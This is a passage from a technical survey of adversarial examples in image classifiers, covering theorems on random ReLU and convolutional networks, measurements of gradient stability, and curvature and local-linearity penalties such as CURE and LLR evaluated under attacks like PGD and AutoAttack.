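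A direct calculation is more informative at ordinary sizes. In a wide random network with n inputs and one hidden layer, a step of length R switches about a fraction R/(π√n) of the neurons and changes the gradient by about √(2R/(π√n)) times its length. With 200,000 neurons and n = 3,072, a step of length 1 switches about 1,150 neurons but changes the gradient by only 11%. An FGSM step of 8/255 switches about 3,700 neurons and changes the gradient by 19%. The linear approximation is worse in deeper networks. For a wide random network with ten hidden layers, the same reasoning gives a gradient change of nearly 60% over the FGSM step.

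Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks numerically, using 100 networks and 100 random inputs for each. With one hidden layer and both n and h above 50, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for every input. The step size hardly depended on n or h. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly but needed larger n and h before every input flipped. The search allowed steps of up to about 14, which is longer than an input with 50 coordinates, so for small n the success rate alone is weak evidence. The nearly constant step size is better evidence, because the perturbation becomes a smaller share of the input as n grows.

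They add that in the ReLU case a single direction, the sum of all aⱼwⱼ, would work for different inputs. The identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 shows why. It splits the network into an exactly linear part and an even part, and the sum of all aⱼwⱼ is the gradient of the linear part, up to a constant factor.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved a related result for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that an attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of about 1, up to logarithmic factors. When the input moves a little, only a few of the strongly active neurons in each layer turn off, and the remaining weights still form a matrix that can't shrink any direction by much.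 The gradient's length therefore stays above a fixed value throughout the neighbourhood. Because the output starts out small, following the gradient soon brings it to zero. The proof doesn't support near-linearity, since it would hold even if the gradient turned sharply along the way.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the one-step result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. They write the change in the gradient between two inputs as a sum with one term per hidden layer, where each term depends on which neurons in that layer have switched. The size of a term depends on the narrowest earlier layer, because a ball of inputs has the fewest dimensions there. They then show that the sum is small compared with the gradient.

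Depth weakens their guarantee. The proof allows the gradient to halve at every layer, and the distance to the adversarial example grows by a constant factor per layer. They also prove that if the depth grows as a power of n, a random ReLU network is almost constant and so has no adversarial examples nearby. The width condition in the detailed proof is again far from practice. With ℓ hidden layers, the narrowest layer must have at least

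(C · ℓ · log d_max)^(240ℓ)

neurons, where d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. If C were 1, this would exceed 10²⁰⁰ even for one hidden layer.

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width, proving that even wider random networks are not robust. Very wide random networks approach a well-understood limit called a Gaussian process, so a theorem that stopped at exponential width might suggest that still wider networks are robust. Their proof uses the structure of the gradient at x. The activations depend on the first-layer weights wⱼ only through the numbers wⱼ · x, and the parts of the weights perpendicular to x are independent of those numbers. This lets them calculate the outputs before and after the step together, without showing that the function is nearly linear in every direction.

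Their result covers most activation functions, but they note that the scale of the input matters. If every neuron has a threshold of 1 and the input is much shorter than √n, all the neurons are off and a small perturbation changes nothing.

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth have adversarial examples, regardless of the number of channels. The proof doesn't use linearity. Rotating an input doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer's output. If the activations are odd functions, meaning that ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), the network is positive on half of the input's rotated copies and negative on the other half. In high dimension, almost every point on a sphere is close to any set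 that covers half of it, so a typical input has an input of the other class nearby. ReLU isn't odd, so for ReLU networks Daniely proves separately that neither sign is too rare.

This argument shows that adversarial examples exist but gives no way to find them. The guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of channels at each input position grows, but a colour image has only three, so the theorem gives no useful bound for an ordinary convolution over pixels. It might give one for a network whose first layer takes large, separate patches as input.

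Daniely and Mehalel (2026) return to near-linearity in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They prove that, for suitable random convolutional networks with smooth activations, one gradient step of constant length flips the sign with probability at least 95%. The idea behind the proof is that the output is at most a in absolute value, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that ball, so following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the sign. A more technical version covers a single step. They conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs.

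| Result | Random network | Condition on width | How to find the example | Is the gradient nearly constant nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed depth, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Many small gradient steps | Not shown |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in n; ReLU also needs more than n log² n | One gradient step | Yes, in all directions |
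| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed depth, ReLU | No exponential gaps between layers | One gradient step | Yes, in all directions |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more hidden layers, most activations | None, as long as the widths grow | One gradient step | Only along the gradient |
| Daniely | Convolutional, fixed depth for ReLU | No upper limit | No method | Not used |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth | Limited growth in channels from layer to layer | One gradient step | Yes, in all directions |

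Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that the key step in this line of work is to show that the gradient at the input is large. A linear function with random weights also has a large gradient compared with its typical output. Near-linearity makes the attack easy to analyse and lets it succeed in one step, but Daniely and Schacham did not rely on it.

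Dirksen and colleagues also show that in wide random ReLU networks without biases, the steepest slope anywhere in the input space exceeds the slope at a typical input by a factor of at most C√ln(eL), where C is a constant and L is the number of hidden layers. For ten layers, √ln(eL) is about 1.8. Such a network is therefore almost equally steep everywhere, like a linear function, but the bound doesn't limit how much the gradient's direction changes.

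### Measurements on adversarially trained networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack on the assumption that trained networks are nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale. AutoAttack aims its targeted attacks at the nine rival classes with the highest logits. MALT starts with the 100 highest and ranks them by

(gap between the two logits) / (length of the difference between their gradients).

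This is the linear formula for the distance to the decision boundary. MALT then runs APGD, a variant of PGD with no parameters to tune, against the nine classes that are nearest according to this formula.

On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, Swin-L, robust accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. Across nine models the difference was at most 0.07 percentage points, and MALT fooled the network on every image that AutoAttack did. MALT was also about five times faster on ImageNet. The researchers count 1,900 passes through the network per image for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack. Most of the saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other components, one of which uses 5,000 passes. Still, the gradients at the clean image evidently contain useful information about which classes are close, since on one image MALT succeeded against the class with the 52nd-highest logit,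 which AutoAttack never tries. But MALT's ranking only has to put a vulnerable class among the first nine, so a rough linear approximation is enough.

Melamed and colleagues also measured the change in the gradient directly. They moved each test image x by a perturbation v in 100 equal steps and calculated, after each step,

‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network. This is 0 for a linear network and 1 when the gradient has changed by its own length. They used a WRN-28-10 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a budget of 8/255, and Swin-L on ImageNet with 4/255. Both had undergone adversarial training.

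In random directions, the gradient changed very little for both networks, and the amount varied little between images. Along the gradient direction, it also changed very little over each of the 100 steps, but these changes added up to a larger total, with high variance. The full step along the gradient was probably shorter than an FGSM step, because the researchers scaled the gradient itself to an l∞ norm of ε. This moves one coordinate by ε and most others by much less, while the random perturbation and FGSM move every coordinate by ε. If so, the gradient changed more over the shorter step along the gradient than over the longer random one, and these measurements don't show how much it changes over a full FGSM step.

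ImageNet inputs have 150,528 coordinates, 49 times as many as CIFAR-100 inputs, yet Melamed and colleagues found that the average change in the gradient direction was nearly the same for both. They read this as support for mesoscopic near-linearity, because the change didn't increase with dimension. That reading seems generous, since Bubeck and colleagues define mesoscopic near-linearity as a relative change that goes to zero as the input dimension n grows, and the measured change didn't shrink.

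The comparison is a weak test of the theory. A fixed change per pixel is the same fraction of the image's length in any dimension, so a larger n alone would not make a random network more linear over such a step. The ImageNet budget was half as large, however, and a network should be closer to linear over a smaller step. Two networks with different architectures also can't establish a trend.

In a second experiment, Melamed and colleagues plotted the logits between an image and its adversarial example, next to the straight lines that the gradient at the image predicts. The curves stayed close to the lines but did not match them exactly. The logits looked less linear for one image on which AutoAttack had failed. The researchers conjecture that this is because an adversarial example is hard to find for that image, and that such images cause the high variance in the first experiment. If so,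 the linear approximation is least reliable for the images that matter most when two strong attacks disagree.

### Comparing ordinary and robust networks

The near-linearity of adversarially trained networks may come from their training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared three versions of a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Swin Transformers use smooth activations, so the results apply to ReLU networks only by analogy.

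Local linearity error, a measure taken from earlier work, uses two random points in the box of perturbations and a third point on the line between them. It is the average squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. Normalised curvature is the norm of the Hessian of the loss divided by the norm of the gradient.

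| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Local linearity error | Gradient length | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.00355 | 28.7 | About 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 51.6% | 0.0000186 | 0.31 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 56.2% | 0.0000082 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

The average local linearity error was about 190 times smaller with the gradient penalty and 430 times smaller with adversarial training. The errors varied widely between images, but comparing their logarithms, which reduces the influence of outliers, still gives a difference of about two orders of magnitude.

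This gap overstates the difference in linearity for two reasons. First, the error is squared. The typical deviation from a straight line, in units of loss, is about 0.06 for the ordinary network and 0.003 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of about 20. Second, the error depends on the scale of the loss as well as its shape. Multiplying a function by ten makes its error a hundred times larger without making it less linear. The ordinary network's average gradient was about 90 times as long, so relative to its slope it deviated no more than the robust networks did in random directions.

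Normalised curvature doesn't have this problem, because dividing by the length of the gradient removes the scale. It was thousands of times larger for the ordinary network than for the robust ones. A value of 10,000 means that, in the most curved direction, the gradient would change by its own length over a distance of about 0.0001. For the robust networks the distance is about 0.46. A perturbation of 4/255 in every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image has an l2 length of 6.1, so if the curvature stays the same, even the robust networks are far from linear over the whole box. But an attack doesn't have to follow the most curved direction, which is why MALT's linear ranking can still work.

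Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tracked the loss on the way from an input to its PGD example. For both robust networks, the loss and the size of its gradient rose considerably, so the loss was not linear along the attack. Some of this nonlinearity may come from the cross-entropy loss, which can look less linear than the logits.

The most direct evidence for ordinary ReLU networks comes from ExactLine, which found that the gradient differed from its starting value by over 250% on average along successful FGSM steps. In a random network, the gradient would change by about 19% over an 8/255 step with one hidden layer and by nearly 60% with ten. The networks and budgets may not match, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training makes the gradient much less stable at this distance.

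*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives a less pessimistic picture. The paper reports how far a linear approximation holds in fully connected MNIST networks, using 50 images and input directions ranked by how strongly the output responds to them. The approximation counts as valid while the cosine similarity between its output and the network's true output stays above 0.95. In untrained networks, it held over distances of 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, it held to about 0.4 in the directions with the strongest response and about 1.2 in those with the weakest.

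Training therefore made these networks more linear mainly in the directions least useful to an attacker. In the directions that change the output fastest, the range was about the same as the best case before training. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the common MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel allows l2 changes of up to 8.4, so the measured ranges are short in comparison. Cosine similarity is also a lenient test, because it ignores errors in the size of the output.

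### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

The theorems describe untrained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. The case for a connection is strongest in directions that training doesn't affect. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi had shown that if all the training data lie in a subspace, the parts of the first-layer weights perpendicular to it keep their random starting values. Melamed and colleagues use this to prove that the corresponding part of the gradient barely changes when the input leaves the subspace. Their proof covers trained networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation whose slope never falls below a positive constant, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

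The numerical guarantee is weak. If 90% of 3,072 directions are missing from the data, the network has 3,072 neurons, and the activation's slope changes at a rate of at most 1, then a step of length 1 changes the gradient by at most about 1.3, with 95% confidence. The matching lower bound on the gradient's length is below the activation's smallest slope, which is usually under 1. Lowering the bound on the change to 0.1 would take about 650,000 missing directions.

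An experiment by Daniely and Schacham gives some support for the distances in the theorems. They trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, after scaling each image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, not far above the theoretical distance of about 1. Their attack took many steps, so the result shows only that the gradient was large enough to lead to a nearby boundary, not that it was stable.

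The theorems strongly support the linear explanation's claim that many small changes can add up in a network with nonlinear units, even when thousands of ReLUs switch. They give much less support to its claim that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable because their gradients are stable. In these measurements, the ordinary networks had less stable gradients than the others and were easier to fool.

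The size of the gradient fits the vulnerability better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss for ResNet-50, an image classifier that uses ReLUs. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training reduced the average sum from 3,013 to 57 and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 35%.

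## Penalties on curvature and on deviation from linearity

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, and it also makes the loss flatter and more linear around the data. This is compatible with the 2014 argument, which blames linearity for the vulnerability, because the steepness of a function is different from the change in its slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) pointed out the apparent conflict in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, and called it "somewhat surprising" that networks needed less curvature to become robust.

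### Steepness and change of slope

Qin and colleagues combine the two in one inequality. For every change δ within the perturbation budget,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The left side is the actual change in the loss. The gradient term, |δ · ∇L(x)|, is the size of the change predicted by the gradient at x, and γ is the largest gap between the actual and predicted changes anywhere in the box. The bound follows from adding and subtracting δ · ∇L(x) on the left and applying the triangle inequality. For an l∞ budget of ε, the gradient term can reach ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the ε · m · n of the linear argument.

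The inequality holds for any function that has a gradient at x, so we can check it on the two-neuron network. With a budget of 0.25, the linear approximation at (1, 0.4) changes by at most 0.5 and γ is 0.15, so the output can change by at most 0.65. FGSM reaches this bound, moving the output from 0.6 to −0.05.

A linear score has γ = 0 whatever its slope, so linearity alone doesn't determine whether a classifier is robust. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s had a linear score, and FGSM fooled it on 99% of the digits because its slopes were large enough for the pixel changes to shift the score by more than the margin. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for images with a black or white right half is also linear, but its weights match the pattern that separates the classes, so an attack of 8/255 per pixel removes only about 6% of the margin. The 2014 argument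 therefore depends on the size of the gradient term compared with the margin, and linearity guarantees only that nothing else adds to that term.

The opposite case, called gradient masking, is a tiny gradient with a large γ. The gradient then predicts almost no change in the loss, so FGSM finds no adversarial example, although the loss may be very high elsewhere in the box. A network is safe only if both the gradient and γ are small.

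### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Comparing each network before and after this further training isolates the effect of the adversarial examples.

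They measured curvature by the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in one direction. To estimate them, they compared the gradients at two points a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h,

where H is the Hessian and z a direction. The finite distance matters for ReLU networks, because only a step that crosses region edges picks up the jumps in the gradient.

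On average over 100 test images, a few eigenvalues of the original networks were large and the rest were close to zero. Training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the large ones. This fits with Sotoudeh and Thakur, who counted fewer linear pieces in robust networks.

The change also affected how much an attack gained from extra steps. At a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, while the retrained network classified 61.0% and 56.9% correctly. The extra steps lowered accuracy by about 38 points on the original network but only about 4 on the retrained one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it "somewhat paradoxical" that a simple attack works nearly as well as a complex one on the more robust network. The inequality explains this, because a small γ makes the linear approximation at x accurate across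 the whole box, which helps both the attacker and the defender.

Qin and colleagues found that the number of attack steps in training determines whether the loss becomes linear. They trained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps, then used 50 steps to search for γ. Their test attack targeted every wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
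|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A cross-entropy loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005 for the correct class, so a γ of 10 leaves room for confident mistakes that the gradient doesn't predict. The jump between two and four steps probably occurs because a longer attack finds high-loss points away from the corner that the gradient at x leads to. Training then lowers the loss at those points, which shrinks γ. Going from four to 16 steps added only 0.2 points.

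### Why lower curvature helps

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues supported these measurements with a small calculation. They approximate the loss around x by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the class, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The smallest l2 change that fools the classifier then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

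The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of highest curvature. On CIFAR-10 the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, against roughly 0.02 for two random directions. With c = 1, the formula gives these distances:

| Largest curvature ν | Gradient of length 1 | Gradient of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
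| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With no curvature, halving the gradient doubles the distance to the decision boundary. At a curvature of 100, halving it barely increases the distance, because the loss is nearly flat at x but rises steeply a short way from it. A defence that shrinks only the gradient at x can therefore look much better than it is. The calculation assumes that one quadratic describes the loss all the way to the boundary, which is a strong assumption for a ReLU network whose gradient jumps hundreds of times on the way.

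### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Low curvature could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. They called the method curvature regularization (CURE).

An ideal penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. Every direction costs a backward pass, though, and only a few directions have high curvature. Earlier work had found that the gradient is one of them, so they used a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The penalty is

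‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖².

They added it to the ordinary loss, took normally trained networks and retrained them for 20 epochs (passes through the data), raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 1.5 is nearly as long as an FGSM step of 8/255, which has length 1.74. But the paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would be about 300 times shorter than the FGSM step.

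On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE kept 36.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. The figures for the larger WideResNet-28-10 were 41.4%, 45.8% and 0%. On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. The penalty needs two backward passes per update, while a strong attack needs around ten, and CURE also ran for fewer epochs.

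Since a curvature penalty might only hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks, they also ran longer attacks and one that uses no gradients. With 100 steps of PGD, the accuracy of the larger network fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. The gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Both results are what one would expect without gradient masking.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works because it reduces curvature. Their experiment is good evidence that a penalty of this kind produces robustness, but weaker evidence that reduced curvature is the cause, because the penalty also falls whenever the gradients become shorter. Halving the loss function divides the penalty by four without making the function any straighter. Gradient alignment would stay the same, since it depends only on the angle between gradients. CURE may therefore have worked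 partly by reducing steepness, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE falls short of adversarial training either because a second-order penalty misses higher-order effects or because they chose poor settings.

### The local linearity regularizer

Qin and colleagues based their penalty on the inequality itself. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) adds both terms on its right side to the ordinary loss:

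L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ* · ∇L(x)|,

where λ and μ are fixed weights and δ* is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong. Each training step works as follows:

1. Start from a random change δ in the box of allowed perturbations.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the gap |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|, pulling δ back into the box whenever it leaves.
3. Use the final δ as δ*, and calculate the gap and the gradient term there.
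4. Update the weights to reduce the clean loss and both penalties.

The search in step 2 resembles the one in adversarial training, but PGD looks for the point with the highest loss, and LLR looks for the point where the gradient at x predicts the loss least accurately. LLR searches the whole box for this point, whereas CURE compares gradients at a single point chosen in advance.

#### Why γ alone can suffice

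It is not obvious that a network needs the gradient term, because a penalty on γ can reduce the gradient by itself. This follows from the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Take two classes, let p be the probability of the correct one, and suppose that a perturbation changes the margin by Δ. With respect to the margin, the loss has slope −(1 − p) and curvature p(1 − p). The gradient term is then (1 − p)Δ, and the gap between the loss and its linear prediction is about ½p(1 − p)Δ². Dividing the square of the gradient term by the gap gives 2(1 − p)/p, so

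(gradient term)² ≤ (2/p) · gap.

Qin and colleagues prove the version for any number of classes:

|δ · ∇L(x)| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ + e) ).

Here e is the error of a quadratic model of the loss that treats the logits as linear over the box. If p is 0.9, γ is 0.1 and e is negligible, the gradient term is at most 0.47. The cross-entropy loss is curved wherever it has a slope, so it can't be both linear and steep. Other loss functions can be both, and Qin and colleagues note that the bound doesn't hold for losses in general. The bound also depends on the assumption about e, and e includes all the curvature of the logits.

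The same property explains why a penalty on nonlinearity can penalise a steep linear network. Suppose the logits are linear, the margin at x is 5, and an attack lowers it to −5. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but its linear approximation at x gives a rise of only 0.067. The loss has a γ of at least 4.9, even though the logits are linear. Penalising γ on the loss therefore also penalises a network that is steep enough for an attack to cross the decision boundary within the budget.

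In experiments, penalizing γ alone produced most of the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gave 49.38%, and adding the gradient term raised this to 51.13%. The gradient term helped more on ImageNet, where it raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

The penalty also needed fewer attack steps than adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on γ alone and a two-step search kept 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training left no accuracy. Training with the two-step search gave values of γ similar to those from 20-step adversarial training. With a one-step search, LLR's accuracy fell to 1.6%.

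#### Results in 2019

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with several other methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES, one of the strongest at the time, penalizes the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version. Because LLR requires a smooth loss, they also retrained some baselines with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. All the networks below are 40-layer Wide-ResNets. The untargeted attack tries to cause any error, and the multi-targeted attack runs separately towards each wrong class.

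| Training | Activation | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 52.34% | 46.89% |
| Adversarial training | Softplus | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 51.76% | 50.84% |
| TRADES | Softplus | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | Softplus | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | Softplus | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training with softplus was slightly more accurate than LLR under the weaker attack but three points less accurate under the stronger one. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 points from the weaker attack to the stronger, while LLR's fell by 2.1. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training still allows some gradient masking, which a stronger attack exposes. LLR led TRADES by about two points. LLR was not especially fast to train on this network, since its search took 15 steps.

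LLR's savings in training time came on ImageNet, where it took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores and adversarial training took 36. At 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR and a two-step search had 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Both robust accuracies may be too high, because testing covered only 1,000 images and left out the multi-targeted attack, which would have had to run towards all 1,000 classes. That attack hurt adversarial training more on CIFAR-10, so a full test probably would not have reversed the order. The fivefold saving depends on the 30-step baseline, though, and later ImageNet recipes reached much higher robust accuracy with three steps.

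At the larger budget of 16/255, LLR did no better than adversarial training. With a ten-step search, its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for the problem to make sense. In one photograph of a bobsled, for example, the attack erased the kerb beside the track and added faint images to the white background.

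### Whether the kink in ReLU matters

Because LLR needs softplus, its results apply to ReLU networks only indirectly. In the table above, replacing ReLU with softplus raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training by 2.9 points but lowered that of TRADES by 0.3 points. These are single comparisons, and the effect could depend on the training method.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the ReLU's kink at zero seriously harms adversarial training. Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights, and they conjectured that the jump in slope at the kink degrades both steps. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255, and it reached 33.0% robust accuracy against 200 steps of PGD.

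They then kept ReLU in the network and changed only the gradient calculation, using the slope of a sharp softplus. Robust accuracy was 34.5% with this change in the attack alone, 35.8% in the weight updates alone, and 36.9% in both, while clean accuracy barely changed. The trained networks still used ReLU, so the gain came entirely from better training.

Replacing ReLU itself helped more. Using the same sharp softplus in the network raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU, the function z · sigmoid(z), raised it to 42.3%. Both functions also differ from ReLU in giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To check whether this explained the gains, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it reached 40.3%.

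A further test used ELU, an activation function that is smooth only when its parameter α is 1. Raising α to 2 creates a kink at zero, and robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points from 41.1%. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.5 points for a variant that stays smooth at every α.

Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% on ImageNet with SiLU and a much larger network, EfficientNet-L1, compared with LLR's 47.0%. They attribute this gain mainly to the better activation function and the stronger architecture. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, softplus improved a ResNet-18 by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU made it significantly worse.

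All of this used one-step training, in which the attack depends on a single gradient. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained with ten steps and came to a different view of the kink. For a network with one hidden layer, weights W₁ and w₂, and a smooth activation σ, the Hessian is

H = W₁ᵀ · diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) · W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The curvature of the network therefore grows with σ″, the curvature of the activation. Measurements on adversarially trained ResNet-18s agreed, as activations with higher curvature gave larger Hessian eigenvalues.

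They studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they ranked the smooth activations by maximum curvature, from LiSHT (the highest) to SiLU (the lowest), and used ReLU as the baseline.

| Activation | Robust accuracy on training images, end of training | Robust accuracy on test images, end of training | Robust accuracy on test images, best checkpoint |
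|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

LiSHT is smooth but overfitted more than ReLU, so smoothness alone does not explain the pattern. Singla and colleagues also tested LeakyReLU, which has slope k for negative inputs and so a kink of size 1 − k. The gap between training and test robust accuracy was 4 points when k was 0.5 and 33 points for an ordinary ReLU, where k is 0. Both functions have a kink, so the size of the bend seems to matter more than its sharpness.

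Low curvature closed the gap between training and test accuracy mostly by lowering training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU network had the best robust accuracy in the table with training stopped at the right moment. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was well ahead of ReLU at the end of training, by 24.29% to 18.81%, but level with it at the best checkpoint. Among smooth functions that approach ReLU as a parameter grows, those with the least curvature had the worst test accuracy, 45.24% against 50.63%, evidently because a network with too little curvature can't fit the task. Singla and colleagues add that low-curvature activations may not help very wide networks.

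The kink matters far more for penalties on the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised only the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss on clean images, which corresponds to the gradient term in the inequality. They trained ResNet-50 networks that were identical except for their activations and tested them with AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255. The penalty gave 6.82% robust accuracy with ReLU, 30.00% with GELU and 30.58% with SiLU. With ReLU, clean accuracy also fell to 16.94%. Adversarial training gave robust accuracies of 31.60%, 32.64% and 33.40% respectively, a difference of less than two points between activations.

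This contrast probably arises because reducing a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself. Within a linear region, the input gradient is a product of weight matrices and on/off patterns, and differentiating it treats the patterns as fixed, so the weight updates ignore the jumps that occur when neurons switch. In a smooth network, the slope of each neuron changes gradually, and the updates take this into account. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* treats the ReLU kink similarly in its theory.

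This 2025 paper adds a constant for the jump in the gradient near each non-smooth point, and derives that adversarial training with non-smooth activations has a craggier loss surface. The kink in ReLU doesn't rule out gradient penalties altogether, since CURE had some success with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, using short retraining and a small learning rate.

The gradient penalty came close to adversarial training on a Swin Transformer, which has smooth activations. It was behind by 4.5 points at 4/255, 1.18 points at 2/255 and 0.42 points at 1/255. It took about 63% as much computation per batch as three-step adversarial training.

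### Later attacks and the current leaders

Many defences from these years lost much of their reported robustness under stronger attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other increases a loss based on a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is a random search that doesn't use gradients.

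Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. They measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10 points. The exception was LLR, with 52.84% against the reported 52.81%, which Qin and colleagues had already evaluated with a computationally heavy attack that used 180 restarts. The CURE networks fell from 41.4% to 38.50% and from 36.3% to 33.70%, similar to the 3-point drop for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. These results are good evidence that penalties on curvature and on γ produce real robustness.

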